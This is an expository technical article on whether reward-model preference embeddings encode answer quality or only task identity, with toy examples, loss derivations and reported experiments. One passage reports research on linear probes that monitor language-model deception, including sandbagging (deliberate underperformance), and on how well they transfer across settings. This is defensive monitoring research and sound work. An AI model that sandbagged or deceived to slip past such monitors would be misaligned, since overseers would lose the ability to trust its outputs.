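# Whether Preference Embeddings Encode Evaluation or Only Task Identity

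## What is being asked of a preference embedding

A preference embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a machine-learning model computes for a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a robot's movements. The model is first trained on comparisons of better and worse behaviour. Developers collect these comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write down a formula for good answers. The trained model can then score new behaviour, and its last step is to compute the score from the vector. The vector usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, and no one assigns them meanings. They may encode how good the behaviour is, or mainly which question or task it came from.

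### Four answers and three layouts

Suppose a maths question and a medical question each have a good and a bad answer. The bad maths answer contains an algebra slip, and the bad medical answer recommends a dangerous dose. For simplicity, each vector in this example has only two entries.

| Answer | Grouped by question | Grouped by quality | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good maths | (5, 0) | (0, 1) | (5, 1) |
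| Bad maths | (5, 0) | (0, −1) | (5, −1) |
| Good medical | (−5, 0) | (0, 1) | (−5, 1) |
| Bad medical | (−5, 0) | (0, −1) | (−5, −1) |

In the layout grouped by question, the good and the bad maths answer share a point, so no calculation on the vectors can tell them apart. In practice, encoders rarely send two different texts to exactly the same point, so there would be a small, haphazard gap between them. In the layout grouped by quality, the two good answers share a point, and the vectors no longer show the subject. Some designers aim for this second layout. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training robots from comparisons, is designed to put high-performing movements in one cluster and low-performing ones in another, with a smooth transition between them.

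The layout with separate directions causes most of the confusion. Its four points form a rectangle, ten units long and two high, and the second entry alone ranks every answer correctly. But the nearest neighbour of the good maths answer is the bad maths answer, two units away, while the good medical answer is ten units away. A plot of many such points would show one cluster per subject, and a reader could easily conclude that the embedding stores only the subject.

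Task identity is the prompt, topic, instruction or dataset that a behaviour came from, regardless of the behaviour's quality. Evaluative content is information about how good a behaviour is, in a form that carries over from one task to another. The second definition relies on a distinction between evaluative and descriptive properties. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ice cream, which a model may represent as good or as cold.

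The distinction matters because a vector can separate good answers from bad ones just by describing them. It could record the dose in the medical answers and the sign of a term in the maths answers. Anyone who knew both questions could use these entries to work out which answer was better, but a rule about doses would not help rank the maths answers. Length is harder to distinguish from evaluation. If the better answer is longer in both subjects, a direction for length will rank all four answers correctly and carry over between the tasks, but it will fail if a bad answer is padded until it is longer than the good one.

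### From preference pairs to vectors

The training data consist of preference pairs: two behaviours for the same task, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). A reward model is a model that learns from such pairs to give each behaviour a score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out the common design. A language model serves as the encoder: it takes in a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and produces a vector $h_{x,y}$. A linear scoring head, itself a vector $u$ of the same length, turns this into a single number:

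$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and $h_{x,y}$ is the preference embedding. With the head $u = (0, 1)$, the separate-directions layout gives both good answers a score of 1 and both bad ones a score of −1.

Training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between scores into a probability that the chosen response $y^+$ beats the rejected response $y^-$:

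$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, $-\ln \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. Training adjusts the head, and usually the encoder as well, to make the average loss small. In the example, the scores differ by 2, so the probability is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. In the layout grouped by question, the scores are equal for any head, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss stays at 0.69.

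The phrase "preference embedding" also has a narrower meaning. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives each response to a prompt a vector with an even number of entries, and computes the preference between two responses directly from their vectors, without first reducing each to a score. Such a model can represent preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of single scores can do. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the vector has two entries, one holding the score and the other a constant. In both designs the vector describes a response. Vectors that describe a user are a different object. For example, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) multiplies per-user weights into the response's embedding to get a personal score.

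A contrastive loss acts on the vectors themselves. It takes one example as the anchor, another as the positive and several more as negatives, and, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes the aim, moves the positive's vector closer to the anchor's and the negatives' vectors away from it. The most widely used version is InfoNCE, which comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In the form that Mu and colleagues give, with the letters slightly changed, it reads

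$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/t\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k)/t\big)}$$

Here $z$ is the anchor's vector, $z^+$ is the positive's, and $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the vectors of the positive and $K-1$ negatives. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity of two vectors, often as the cosine of the angle between them. The temperature $t$ is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive from the $K$ candidates if those more similar to the anchor are more likely to be picked. The loss is therefore small when the anchor is much more similar to the positive than to any negative.

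Suppose the good maths answer is the anchor, the good medical answer is the positive and the bad maths answer is the only negative, with cosine similarity and $t = 1$. In the separate-directions layout, the anchor's similarity is −0.92 to the positive and 0.92 to the negative. The loss is about 2.0, far worse than the 0.69 from giving both candidates equal probability. A linear head ranked every answer correctly from these same vectors, but the loss is still high because cosine similarity depends on every direction in the space, not just the one the head uses.

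### Four separate questions

One vector can encode both task identity and evaluative content, so asking whether a preference embedding encodes evaluation or only the task involves separate questions that can have different answers.

1. Presence: can anything recover the quality of a behaviour from its vector?
2. Sharing: does the same direction separate good from bad on different tasks?
3. Dominance: do differences in quality shape the distances between vectors more than differences in task do?
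4. Use: does the model's own output depend on the information about quality?

A speech embedding can encode both who is speaking and what is said. Van den Oord and colleagues used InfoNCE to train an encoder on 100 hours of recorded reading, without labels for the speaker or the words. They then trained linear classifiers on the resulting vectors. These identified the speaker out of 251 with 97.4% accuracy and the speech sound out of 41 with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 1.87% and 27.6% for an untrained network. High accuracy on identity is therefore no evidence that content is missing. How much content is detected also depends on the classifier, since adding one hidden layer to the speech-sound classifier raised its accuracy to 72.5%.

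Sharing can fail while presence holds. If we swap the two medical answers in the rectangle, the good one sits at (−5, −1) and the bad one at (−5, 1). The second entry still separates good from bad perfectly within each subject, but any linear head that ranks the maths pair correctly now ranks the medical pair the wrong way round. An experiment confined to one task cannot detect this. *Silence the Judge* (2026) reports grouping by quality on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Among model-generated solutions, 913 correct ones lay close to a common centre, at a distance of 0.249, while 34 incorrect ones lay scattered at 1.029. This is strong evidence of presence for a fixed question, but it provides little evidence about sharing. The grouping also has a descriptive explanation, since correct solutions to a GSM8K problem all arrive at the same number, whereas incorrect ones can go wrong in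 many ways.

Measurements from ordinary language models suggest that answer quality is present in their internal activations (the numbers inside a network as it processes a text) but does not dominate them. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared the activations for chosen and rejected answers. The two clouds of points mostly overlapped, but their centres were distinct, and the centres came together when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. A linear probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen vectors, told chosen from rejected answers with over 75% accuracy on one dataset and about 60% on another, whose human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. The separation appeared when the researchers averaged the activations over the answer alone and disappeared when they averaged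 over the prompt as well, probably because both answers in a pair share their prompt and this common part obscured the difference.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also found some sign of quality in the distances between hidden states. Hidden states of answers with the same preference label were more similar on average than those of answers with different labels, and the gap widened in deeper layers. To tell whether quality or the prompt affects these distances more, one would have to compare that gap with the gap in similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt and pairs of answers to different prompts.

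Whether a model uses the information in an embedding is a causal question. In a reward model with a linear head, the test is simple because the score depends only on the vector's component along $u$. With $u = (1, 0)$, the rectangle still contains quality, but quality doesn't affect the score. A chatbot has no such single head to inspect, and a probe's success shows only that the probe can extract the information. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by steering, where they add a chosen direction to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

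### What depends on the answers

A reward model earns its keep on prompts that were not in its training data, and there sharing decides the outcome. Razin and colleagues work out how one training step on a pair $(x, y^+, y^-)$ changes the score of some other response $\bar{y}$ to another prompt $\bar{x}$, on the assumption that only the head learns and the encoder stays fixed:

$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle$$

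The step size is $\eta$, and $g$ is a positive number that grows the more the model misjudges the training pair. In the separate-directions layout, the difference in the brackets for the maths pair is (0, 2). Its inner product with the good medical answer is 2 and with the bad one −2, so training on the maths pair improves the ranking of the medical answers. With the medical answers swapped, the same step makes that ranking worse. In the layout grouped by question, the difference is zero and the head learns nothing. If the vectors had a third entry and medical quality was encoded only there, training on maths would not affect the medical pair. Real encoders also change during training, but Razin and colleagues found that the formula's predictions matched their experiments, in which the encoder did learn.

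Dominance matters most to people who use distance itself as the reward. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) averages the vectors of all preferred answers in the training set and rates a new, possibly unfinished answer by its cosine similarity to that average. On maths problems, this made it possible to discard up to 55% of generated tokens (word fragments) with similar or better accuracy. The same rating could mislead across mixed subjects. If the rectangle's training set held three maths questions for every medical one, the average good answer would be (2.5, 1), and the similarities to it would be 0.98 for the good maths answer, 0.84 for the bad maths answer and −0.84 for the good medical answer. Each question's good answer still scores higher than its bad one, but any fixed cut-off that keeps the good medical answer also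 keeps the bad maths answer.

Robotics researchers met this problem early. *VIP* (2022) reports that existing visual encoders, though effective as encoders, gave poor rewards when researchers used the distance between the current image and an image of the goal. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a current variant in which the reward is the cosine similarity between a camera image and a written description of the goal, both embedded by a contrastively trained model. The paper calls such rewards noisy and unreliable, and attributes much of the trouble to the structure of the embeddings rather than to missing information. For example, a pole leaning 15 degrees left is as far from upright as one leaning 15 degrees right and should earn a similar reward, but cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that it will.

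Monitoring, like scoring, depends on a direction being shared across settings, because a safety team may learn a direction for some bad behaviour in one setting and use it to watch for that behaviour in another. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied it to three other kinds of deception. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The transferred probe scored 0.87 on one set, 0.71 on another and 0.61 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on the new sets scored 0.87 to 0.95, even when limited to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most, so the transferred probe missed some of the information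 available in the new settings.

Some directions did carry over. Yoo and Skapars searched those 100 directions for the subset on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer best. Using 8 to 15 of them, on average, raised the score on sandbagging from 0.61 to 0.83. The search used labels from the new setting, so 0.83 is an upper bound on what a monitor could achieve without them. When they instead used the same number of highest-variance directions, the probe scored much lower on the two harder sets. A direction's variance did not predict whether it would be useful in another setting. The experiment covers deception in one layer of one model, but it tests presence, sharing and dominance separately.

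## What the training objectives require an embedding to store

We can answer part of the question from the loss formulas, without training a model. A loss depends on certain comparisons, and a model can keep or drop any information that doesn't affect them. The Bradley-Terry loss compares two answers to the same prompt. InfoNCE compares a positive with negatives the developer chooses, so that choice largely determines which information helps reduce the loss.

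### The constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves free

Take any reward $r(x,y)$ and add a function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Both answers in a preference pair have the same prompt, so the added term cancels:

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = r(x,y^+) + c(x) - r(x,y^-) - c(x) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the rewards only through this difference, so every choice of $c$ gives the same loss on every pair, and no amount of preference data can distinguish $r$ from $r'$. This well-known result is a proposition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, builds on it by treating two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

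In the separate-directions layout, the first entry holds the subject and the second holds the quality. A head $u = (w, 1)$ gives the good and bad maths answers scores of $5w+1$ and $5w-1$, and the good and bad medical answers scores of $-5w+1$ and $-5w-1$. The gap within each subject is 2 for any $w$, so the loss is always 0.13. The score does not depend on the subject when $w = 0$, but when $w = 1$ the bad maths answer scores 4 and the good medical answer scores −4, even though the model ranks both pairs correctly.

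Although Bradley-Terry training on same-prompt pairs does not need the part of the embedding that all answers to a prompt share, it does not remove that part. Being able to decode the task from a reward model is therefore not evidence that the model fails to encode value.

The argument covers only what the answers to a prompt have in common, and the encoder still has to process the prompt. "Rome" is a good answer to a question about Italy's capital and a bad one to a question about France's. If some entries of the vector encoded only the question and the rest only the answer, a linear head would score each part separately and sum the results, so "Rome" would add the same amount to the score under both questions. The encoder therefore has to compute whether the answer matches the question before the head is applied. After that, the final vector no longer needs to identify the question.

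In practice, reward models score different prompts at quite different levels. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimates how much of the variation in six open reward models' scores lay between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of answers with human ratings, the shares ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. The estimate for the human ratings was −0.01, effectively zero. The free constant $c(x)$ cannot be the only cause, because three of the six models learned from numerical ratings with a loss that constrains it. The scores also clustered by original prompt when the researchers replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, so some of the task identity must have reached the score through the answers.

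In the older HelpSteer data, some of this variation looks like task identity but is information about quality. Some prompts in that set have better answers than others, and the between-prompt share of the human ratings is 0.26. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took each model's scores on the set and subtracted the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. They then kept the top-scoring 30% of all answers. The subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the kept answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

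They also tested the effect of the loss directly. For a group of answers to one prompt, the squared error between rewards and ratings splits into a term for the differences between the answers and a term for the group's average. Without the average term, $c(x)$ has no effect on the loss, just as in Bradley-Terry. They trained otherwise matched models with and without the average term, on four answers to each of 5,239 prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the term was slightly better at ranking answers within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so it would have looked better on within-prompt accuracy alone. But the top 30% of answers it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

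*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) found that average rewards can be partly predicted from the prompt alone, whereas an arbitrary $c(x)$ might be expected to make them vary without any pattern. Five chatbots answered 4,000 prompts 32 times each, and reward models trained by Bradley-Terry scored the answers. A linear model then predicted the average reward from an embedding of the prompt, produced by an unrelated off-the-shelf encoder. On held-out prompts it explained 46% to 59% of the variance for one reward model, depending on the chatbot, and 19% to 34% within maths prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning on many prompts with few answers each may push a reward model towards a single scale. The average reward also reflects how well a chatbot handles a prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate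 $c(x)$.

### The density ratio behind InfoNCE

In InfoNCE training, the model has to pick the positive from $N$ candidates for an anchor $a$. The positive comes from a distribution $p^+(y \mid a)$, and the negatives come from another distribution, $p^-(y \mid a)$. Bayes' rule gives the best possible guess. Candidate $y_i$ is the positive with probability

$$P(i \text{ is the positive}) = \frac{p^+(y_i \mid a)\,/\,p^-(y_i \mid a)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p^+(y_j \mid a)\,/\,p^-(y_j \mid a)}$$

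The InfoNCE fraction has the same form, with an exponentiated score in place of each ratio. The loss is lowest when the two match, which happens when the score is

$$s^*(a,y) = \log \frac{p^+(y \mid a)}{p^-(y \mid a)} + c(a)$$

Van den Oord and colleagues derived this for negatives drawn from the overall data distribution, and *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) gives it for an arbitrary noise distribution. An actual encoder can only approximate it, partly because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

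The term $c(a)$ is the same free constant as before, except that it now depends on the anchor. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that it can be any function of the anchor. It cancels when candidates are compared only with others for the same anchor, but it distorts comparisons across anchors. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), on agents that learn to reach goals safely, has to correct for this because each action the agent might take belongs to a separate anchor. Its method removes $c(a)$ by subtracting from each score the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over the negatives.

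To see what the ratio means for preference embeddings, suppose that only an answer's task $t$ and value $v$ matter. The log ratio then splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{p^+(t,v \mid a)}{p^-(t,v \mid a)} = \log \frac{p^+(t \mid a)}{p^-(t \mid a)} + \log \frac{p^+(v \mid t,a)}{p^-(v \mid t,a)}$$

When every candidate comes from the anchor's task, the task part is zero, so only value helps distinguish positives from negatives. Only the task helps if positives and negatives are equally good for each task, because the value part is then zero. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) uses a similar conditional ratio, which contains only the information that remains after accounting for some context. When the negative is a rejected answer to the same prompt, the prompt is that context.

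The Bradley-Terry loss can be seen as a contrastive loss with one negative from the same task. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives it from a contrastive bound with one chosen and one rejected answer. If these are drawn independently from the good and bad answers to a prompt, the best reward is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability among the good answers to its probability among the bad ones, plus a term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. A topic shared by all the answers is equally common in both groups, so it cancels out of the ratio.

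Van den Oord and colleagues measured the effect of the negatives in speech, where the speaker corresponds to the task and the speech sound to value. When they excluded negatives from the anchor's own recording, a linear classifier identified 57.3% of speech sounds from vectors trained with mixed-speaker negatives and 64.6% from vectors trained with same-speaker negatives. When they allowed negatives from that recording, which always come from the same speaker, the two figures were closer, at 64.6% and 65.5%. All four figures are far above the untrained network's, so the easier mixed-speaker negatives weakened the information about speech sounds without removing it.

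In some applications, an embedding only needs to identify the task, so clustering by task is a success. Wang, Bing and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning*, train simulated robots that have to recognise which of many tasks they face. They use a contrastive loss to bring similar tasks together and keep different ones apart, and the robot's controller takes the resulting vector as an input.

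### An example with K tasks

Counting shows how strongly the negatives matter. Suppose there are $K$ tasks, each with equal numbers of good and bad answers, which makes $2K$ equally common cells. The anchor and the positive are two good answers to the same task, and there is one negative. An encoder scores a point if the positive is more similar to the anchor than the negative is, and half a point for a tie. A task-only encoder stores only the task, and a value-only encoder stores only whether the answer is good or bad.

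| Where the negative comes from | Task-only | Value-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer to another task | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Bad answer to the same task | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Any of the $2K$ cells | $1 - \frac{1}{2K}$ | 75% | $1 - \frac{1}{4K}$ |

In the last row, the task-only encoder ties whenever the negative belongs to the anchor's task, which happens with probability $1/K$, and each tie lowers the score by half a point. The value-only encoder ties on every good negative, and half of the negatives are good. An encoder with both codes ties only when the negative comes from the anchor's own cell, which happens with probability $1/(2K)$. Such a negative is a false negative, meaning a good answer to the right task that the loss counts as wrong. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a correction for such cases.

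Adding value to a task code therefore raises accuracy by $1/(4K)$, which is 6.25 percentage points with four tasks and 0.25 points with a hundred. The effect on the loss is also small with many tasks. If the encoder can make gaps in similarity arbitrarily large, the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, for a tie and zero for a clear win. With a hundred tasks, the average loss is 0.0069 for the task-only encoder and 0.0035 with value added, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The task code alone thus removes 99% of the loss from random guessing.

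Real batches contain more than one negative, which helps value if tasks recur within a batch. With $N$ candidates and ties split evenly, an encoder picks the positive with probability

$$\frac{1 - (1-q)^N}{Nq}$$

where $q$ is the chance that a random negative ties with the positive, $1/K$ for the task code and $1/(2K)$ for both codes. With 256 candidates and a hundred tasks, adding value raises the score from 36% to 56%. With 10,000 tasks it goes from 98.7% to 99.4%. Preference data tend to be nearer the second case if every prompt counts as a task. HelpSteer2's training set, for instance, has 10,160 prompts with two answers each.

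A developer can change the balance between task and value information in the embedding by adding the rejected answer to the negatives. Suppose each anchor has two negatives, a bad answer to its own task and a good answer to another task. A task-only encoder can't distinguish the positive from the bad answer, and a value-only encoder can't distinguish it from the good answer to the other task. Both score 50%, and only an encoder that stores both task and value scores 100%.

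Same-task negatives don't guarantee that an embedding stores evaluative content that carries over between tasks. The encoder only has to separate good answers from bad ones within each task, so it could use a different feature for each, such as the dose in medicine and the sign of a term in maths. Requiring shared content also means using a good answer to a different task as the positive, with a bad answer to the anchor's task as the negative. A task-only encoder then scores 0%, because it always picks the negative. An encoder can succeed only by making good answers to different tasks more similar to each other than good and bad answers to the same task are.

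Developers have to make this choice when a dataset has only one chosen answer per prompt, because it contains no second good answer to serve as a same-task positive. The example also simplifies in other ways. In real data, value comes in degrees and tasks overlap, and no real encoder stores one kind of information perfectly and nothing else. The counts show how much an encoder can gain from storing each kind of information, but a network may still learn more about value than the loss requires.

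### How one update carries over to another task

The loss determines what is enough for a good score on the training pairs, but whether training on one task improves the ranking on another depends on the vectors themselves. For a training pair, the chosen-minus-rejected difference is $d = h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}$. With the vectors fixed, a gradient step changes the head from $u$ to $u + \eta g d$, so the head moves only along $d$. Another answer's score therefore changes by $\eta g \langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}}, d \rangle$, which is the update formula of Razin and colleagues. An update carries over to a new answer to the extent that the answer's vector points in the direction of $d$.

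Now suppose each vector is the sum of a task part and an answer part, $h_{x,y} = m_x + b_{x,y}$. The training prompt's task part $m_x$ drops out of $d$ because both answers contain it. The new prompt's task part $m_{\bar{x}}$ is still there, and it contributes $\eta g \langle m_{\bar{x}}, d \rangle$ to the change in score. But this amount is the same for every answer to $\bar{x}$, so it only shifts $c(\bar{x})$. The gap between a good and a bad answer to the new prompt changes by

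$$\eta\, g\, \big\langle b_{\bar{x},\bar{y}^+} - b_{\bar{x},\bar{y}^-},\; b_{x,y^+} - b_{x,y^-} \big\rangle$$

and neither task part appears in it. However large the task parts are, they have no effect on how the update changes the ranking within a prompt.

They can affect scores across prompts. Suppose the good maths answer is also slightly more typical of maths than the bad one, with vectors (5.2, 1) and (4.8, −1), so that $d = (0.4, 2)$. The medical answers stay at (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). In units of $\eta g$, one update on the maths pair changes the good medical answer's score by $-2 + 2 = 0$ and the bad one's by $-2 - 2 = -4$. The gap between them grows by 4, as it should, but the medical answers lose an average of 2 points while the maths answers gain an average of 2. Repeated updates would build up an offset between subjects that no preference pair specified and no same-prompt test would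 reveal.

The cancellation also depends on the task part being purely additive. It generally fails if a model rescales its vectors to length 1, as cosine similarity effectively does, because the two answers' vectors may have different lengths, and dividing each by its length leaves different amounts of the task part. It also fails if the task changes the direction that represents quality. When the encoder learns along with the head, extra terms appear, which Razin and colleagues consider hard to interpret because they depend on the network's architecture.

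Razin and colleagues also show that the head's direction converges to that of the max-margin head, the shortest $u$ with $\langle u, d \rangle \geq 1$ for every training pair. The result assumes fixed vectors, one-token answers in training, small enough steps, and pairs that some linear head can rank perfectly. The max-margin $u$ is a combination of the differences $d$, so it gives no weight to a direction in which no training pair differs. A pure task direction would therefore stop affecting the score in the limit but remain in the embedding.

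A head can fit many tasks perfectly even if they share no quality direction. Suppose maths answers differ only in the second entry, with $d = (0, 2, 0)$, and medical answers only in the third, with $d = (0, 0, 2)$. The max-margin head is $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$, which ranks both pairs correctly. It would do no better than chance on a legal question whose quality lay in a fourth entry. Embeddings with thousands of entries can hold many such task-specific directions, and only a test on tasks left out of training can show whether a model relies on them.

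Razin and colleagues observed carry-over in a small experiment. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement, trained reward models on them, and tested the models on paraphrases. Models with a linear head ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, on both training prompts and new ones. Implicit reward models, which use a language model's own probabilities for an answer as its score, ranked about 2% of the pairs correctly. As the theory requires, the embedding differences between paraphrased answers had a positive inner product with the max-margin head in all cases for models built on instruction-tuned chatbots, and in about 97% of cases for those built on plain language models.

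However, agreement is a descriptive property, and it decided every pair. When trained on general chat and tested on maths and code, or the reverse, implicit reward models did about as well as those with a linear head, and sometimes better. The linear head's advantage was in recognising familiar content in new words, which is much easier than recognising quality in a new subject.

### Shortcuts and suppressed features

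The $K$-task counts suggest that a network trained with random negatives may never learn value if the task code alone is nearly enough to satisfy the training objective. Researchers on contrastive learning call this feature suppression and have studied it mostly in images, where a network may rely on colour and ignore shape.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss whether it keeps or discards any one feature of an image. The proof assumes that the features are independent of each other and spread uniformly over a sphere, and that there are infinitely many negatives. They also trained 33 encoders on synthetic images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with lower loss tended to be better at colour and worse at shape and texture. Harder negatives or a lower temperature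 reversed this pattern and made the encoders worse at colour. A falling contrastive loss is therefore not reliable evidence that an embedding captures quality better.

Robinson and colleagues also show that if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses it, meaning that the vectors have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. If each batch came from a single task, the embedding would therefore lose task identity altogether. Bradley-Terry training does not have this effect, even though the responses in each pair share a prompt. In their setting, the lowest loss requires each batch to spread evenly over the whole sphere, so two tasks cannot occupy different regions. Nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss with a linear head spreads the vectors out.

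The loss permits several solutions, so the one reached depends on the training process. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) study the solution with the smallest weights, reasoning that gradient descent favours simple solutions. When a linear model's embedding has too few entries for all the features, this solution keeps those that vary most across examples and drops the rest, which can include the class a user cares about. More entries help, as a test with neural networks showed. After Xue and colleagues added a random bit to each image in a standard collection, widening the network from 4 to 128 raised the accuracy of a class readout from 23.5% to 57.4%.

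In a variant that looks more like preference training with in-batch negatives, nearly every example has its own irrelevant feature, which is identical in the anchor and positive, while the class feature differs slightly between them. The smallest-weight solution then does not use the class feature at all, however large the embedding. A prompt could act as the irrelevant feature, since it is almost unique to its example and the anchor and a same-task positive share it word for word. Answer quality would correspond to the class feature, because two good answers are never quite equal in quality.

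The likeness is limited. Xue and colleagues assume that class and irrelevant features are separate, perpendicular parts of the input, and that every combination is equally common. In preference data, however, what counts as good depends on the prompt, and some prompts attract better answers than others. Robinson and colleagues assume a uniform spread over a sphere, whereas quality comes in a few grades. Most importantly, both theories describe which features a model ends up with when the contrastive loss is its only source of them. A reward model usually begins as a language model, and Galatolo and Beloucif could already read answer quality from such a model's activations using probes. To suppress quality, fine-tuning would have to erase that information or prevent it from getting stronger, and neither theory predicts how quickly this would happen.

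Grouping by quality carries the opposite risk, that the embedding loses task identity. If a developer labels all good answers as one class and all bad answers as another, the tasks become subclasses, and Xue and colleagues show that the smallest-weight solution of a supervised contrastive loss merges subclasses. In their experiment on 100 kinds of image in 20 groups, the network learned to tell the kinds apart during roughly the first 200 passes through the data, then partly lost that ability. Its final accuracy on the 100 kinds was 26%, against 41% when they mixed in an unsupervised contrastive loss. A preference embedding trained this way could encode task identity early and lose it later, so a task probe's result may depend on when training stopped.

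The theory doesn't transfer to ordinary reward models mainly because task identity cannot be a shortcut on same-prompt pairs. Both answers share the same task, so identifying it does nothing to lower the Bradley-Terry loss. A shortcut has to rely on something that differs between the two answers, as length, formatting and a confident tone can.

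## False negatives in contrastive preference training

A negative is false if it shares with the anchor the property the embedding should capture, so which negatives are false depends on the target. In the example with $K$ tasks, the target was task and value together, so only good answers to the anchor's own task were false negatives. If the anchor is a good answer to a maths question, the possible negatives are classified as follows.

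| Negative | Target: task | Target: quality | Target: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another good answer to the maths question | False | False | False |
| Bad answer to the maths question | False | Correct | Correct |
| Good answer to a medical question | Correct | False | Correct |
| Bad answer to a medical question | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Suppose a developer fills each batch with chosen answers only, one per prompt, and uses the other answers in the batch as negatives. These negatives are all correct if the embedding should identify the prompt, but they are all false if it should capture quality, because every answer in the batch was chosen. To train for quality, the developer would have to add rejected answers, since filtering out the false negatives would leave none.

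Search systems have a similar problem when one answer is right for several questions. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained small networks on top of frozen language models to place an exam question close to its correct answer. The negatives were the question's own wrong options and the correct answers to other questions in the batch. Short answers such as drug names recur in this dataset, and 64.5% of the 134,416 training questions share their answer with at least one other question. Mantha therefore masks any in-batch answer whose text matches the question's correct answer. The matching ignores only differences in capitalization and punctuation, so a synonym would still count as a negative.

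Constantinides, Lin and Patel (2025), in *Towards Building General Purpose Embedding Models for Industry 4.0 Agents*, could make less use of such a mask. Their model matches machines to the sensors that can monitor them, among other tasks. An average machine has 12.6 suitable sensors out of 53, so a sensor picked at random would be suitable 24% of the time. They found that a loss with in-batch negatives did worse than one with labelled negatives, and attributed this to false negatives. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false negatives, because the two losses have different formulas and only one used the labelled negatives.

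### Sampling bias and the debiased loss

In 2020, Chuang and colleagues worked out how false negatives affect contrastive learning without labels, where negatives are random examples from the whole dataset. They assume every example belongs to a hidden class. A random example shares the anchor's class with probability $\tau^+$ and has a different class with probability $\tau^- = 1 - \tau^+$. The InfoNCE denominator is $\phi(y^+)$ plus the sum of $\phi(y_i)$ over $N$ negatives, where $\phi(y) = \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_y)/t)$ is the exponentiated similarity between the anchor and an example $y$.

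In the unbiased loss, the $N$ negatives $y_i$ come from $p^-$, the distribution of examples outside the anchor's class. In the biased loss, which people can compute without labels, they come from the overall distribution $p$. Chuang and colleagues prove that the biased loss is an upper bound on the unbiased one, apart from correction terms. But lowering the biased loss may not help much, because the gap between the two can widen as the unbiased loss falls.

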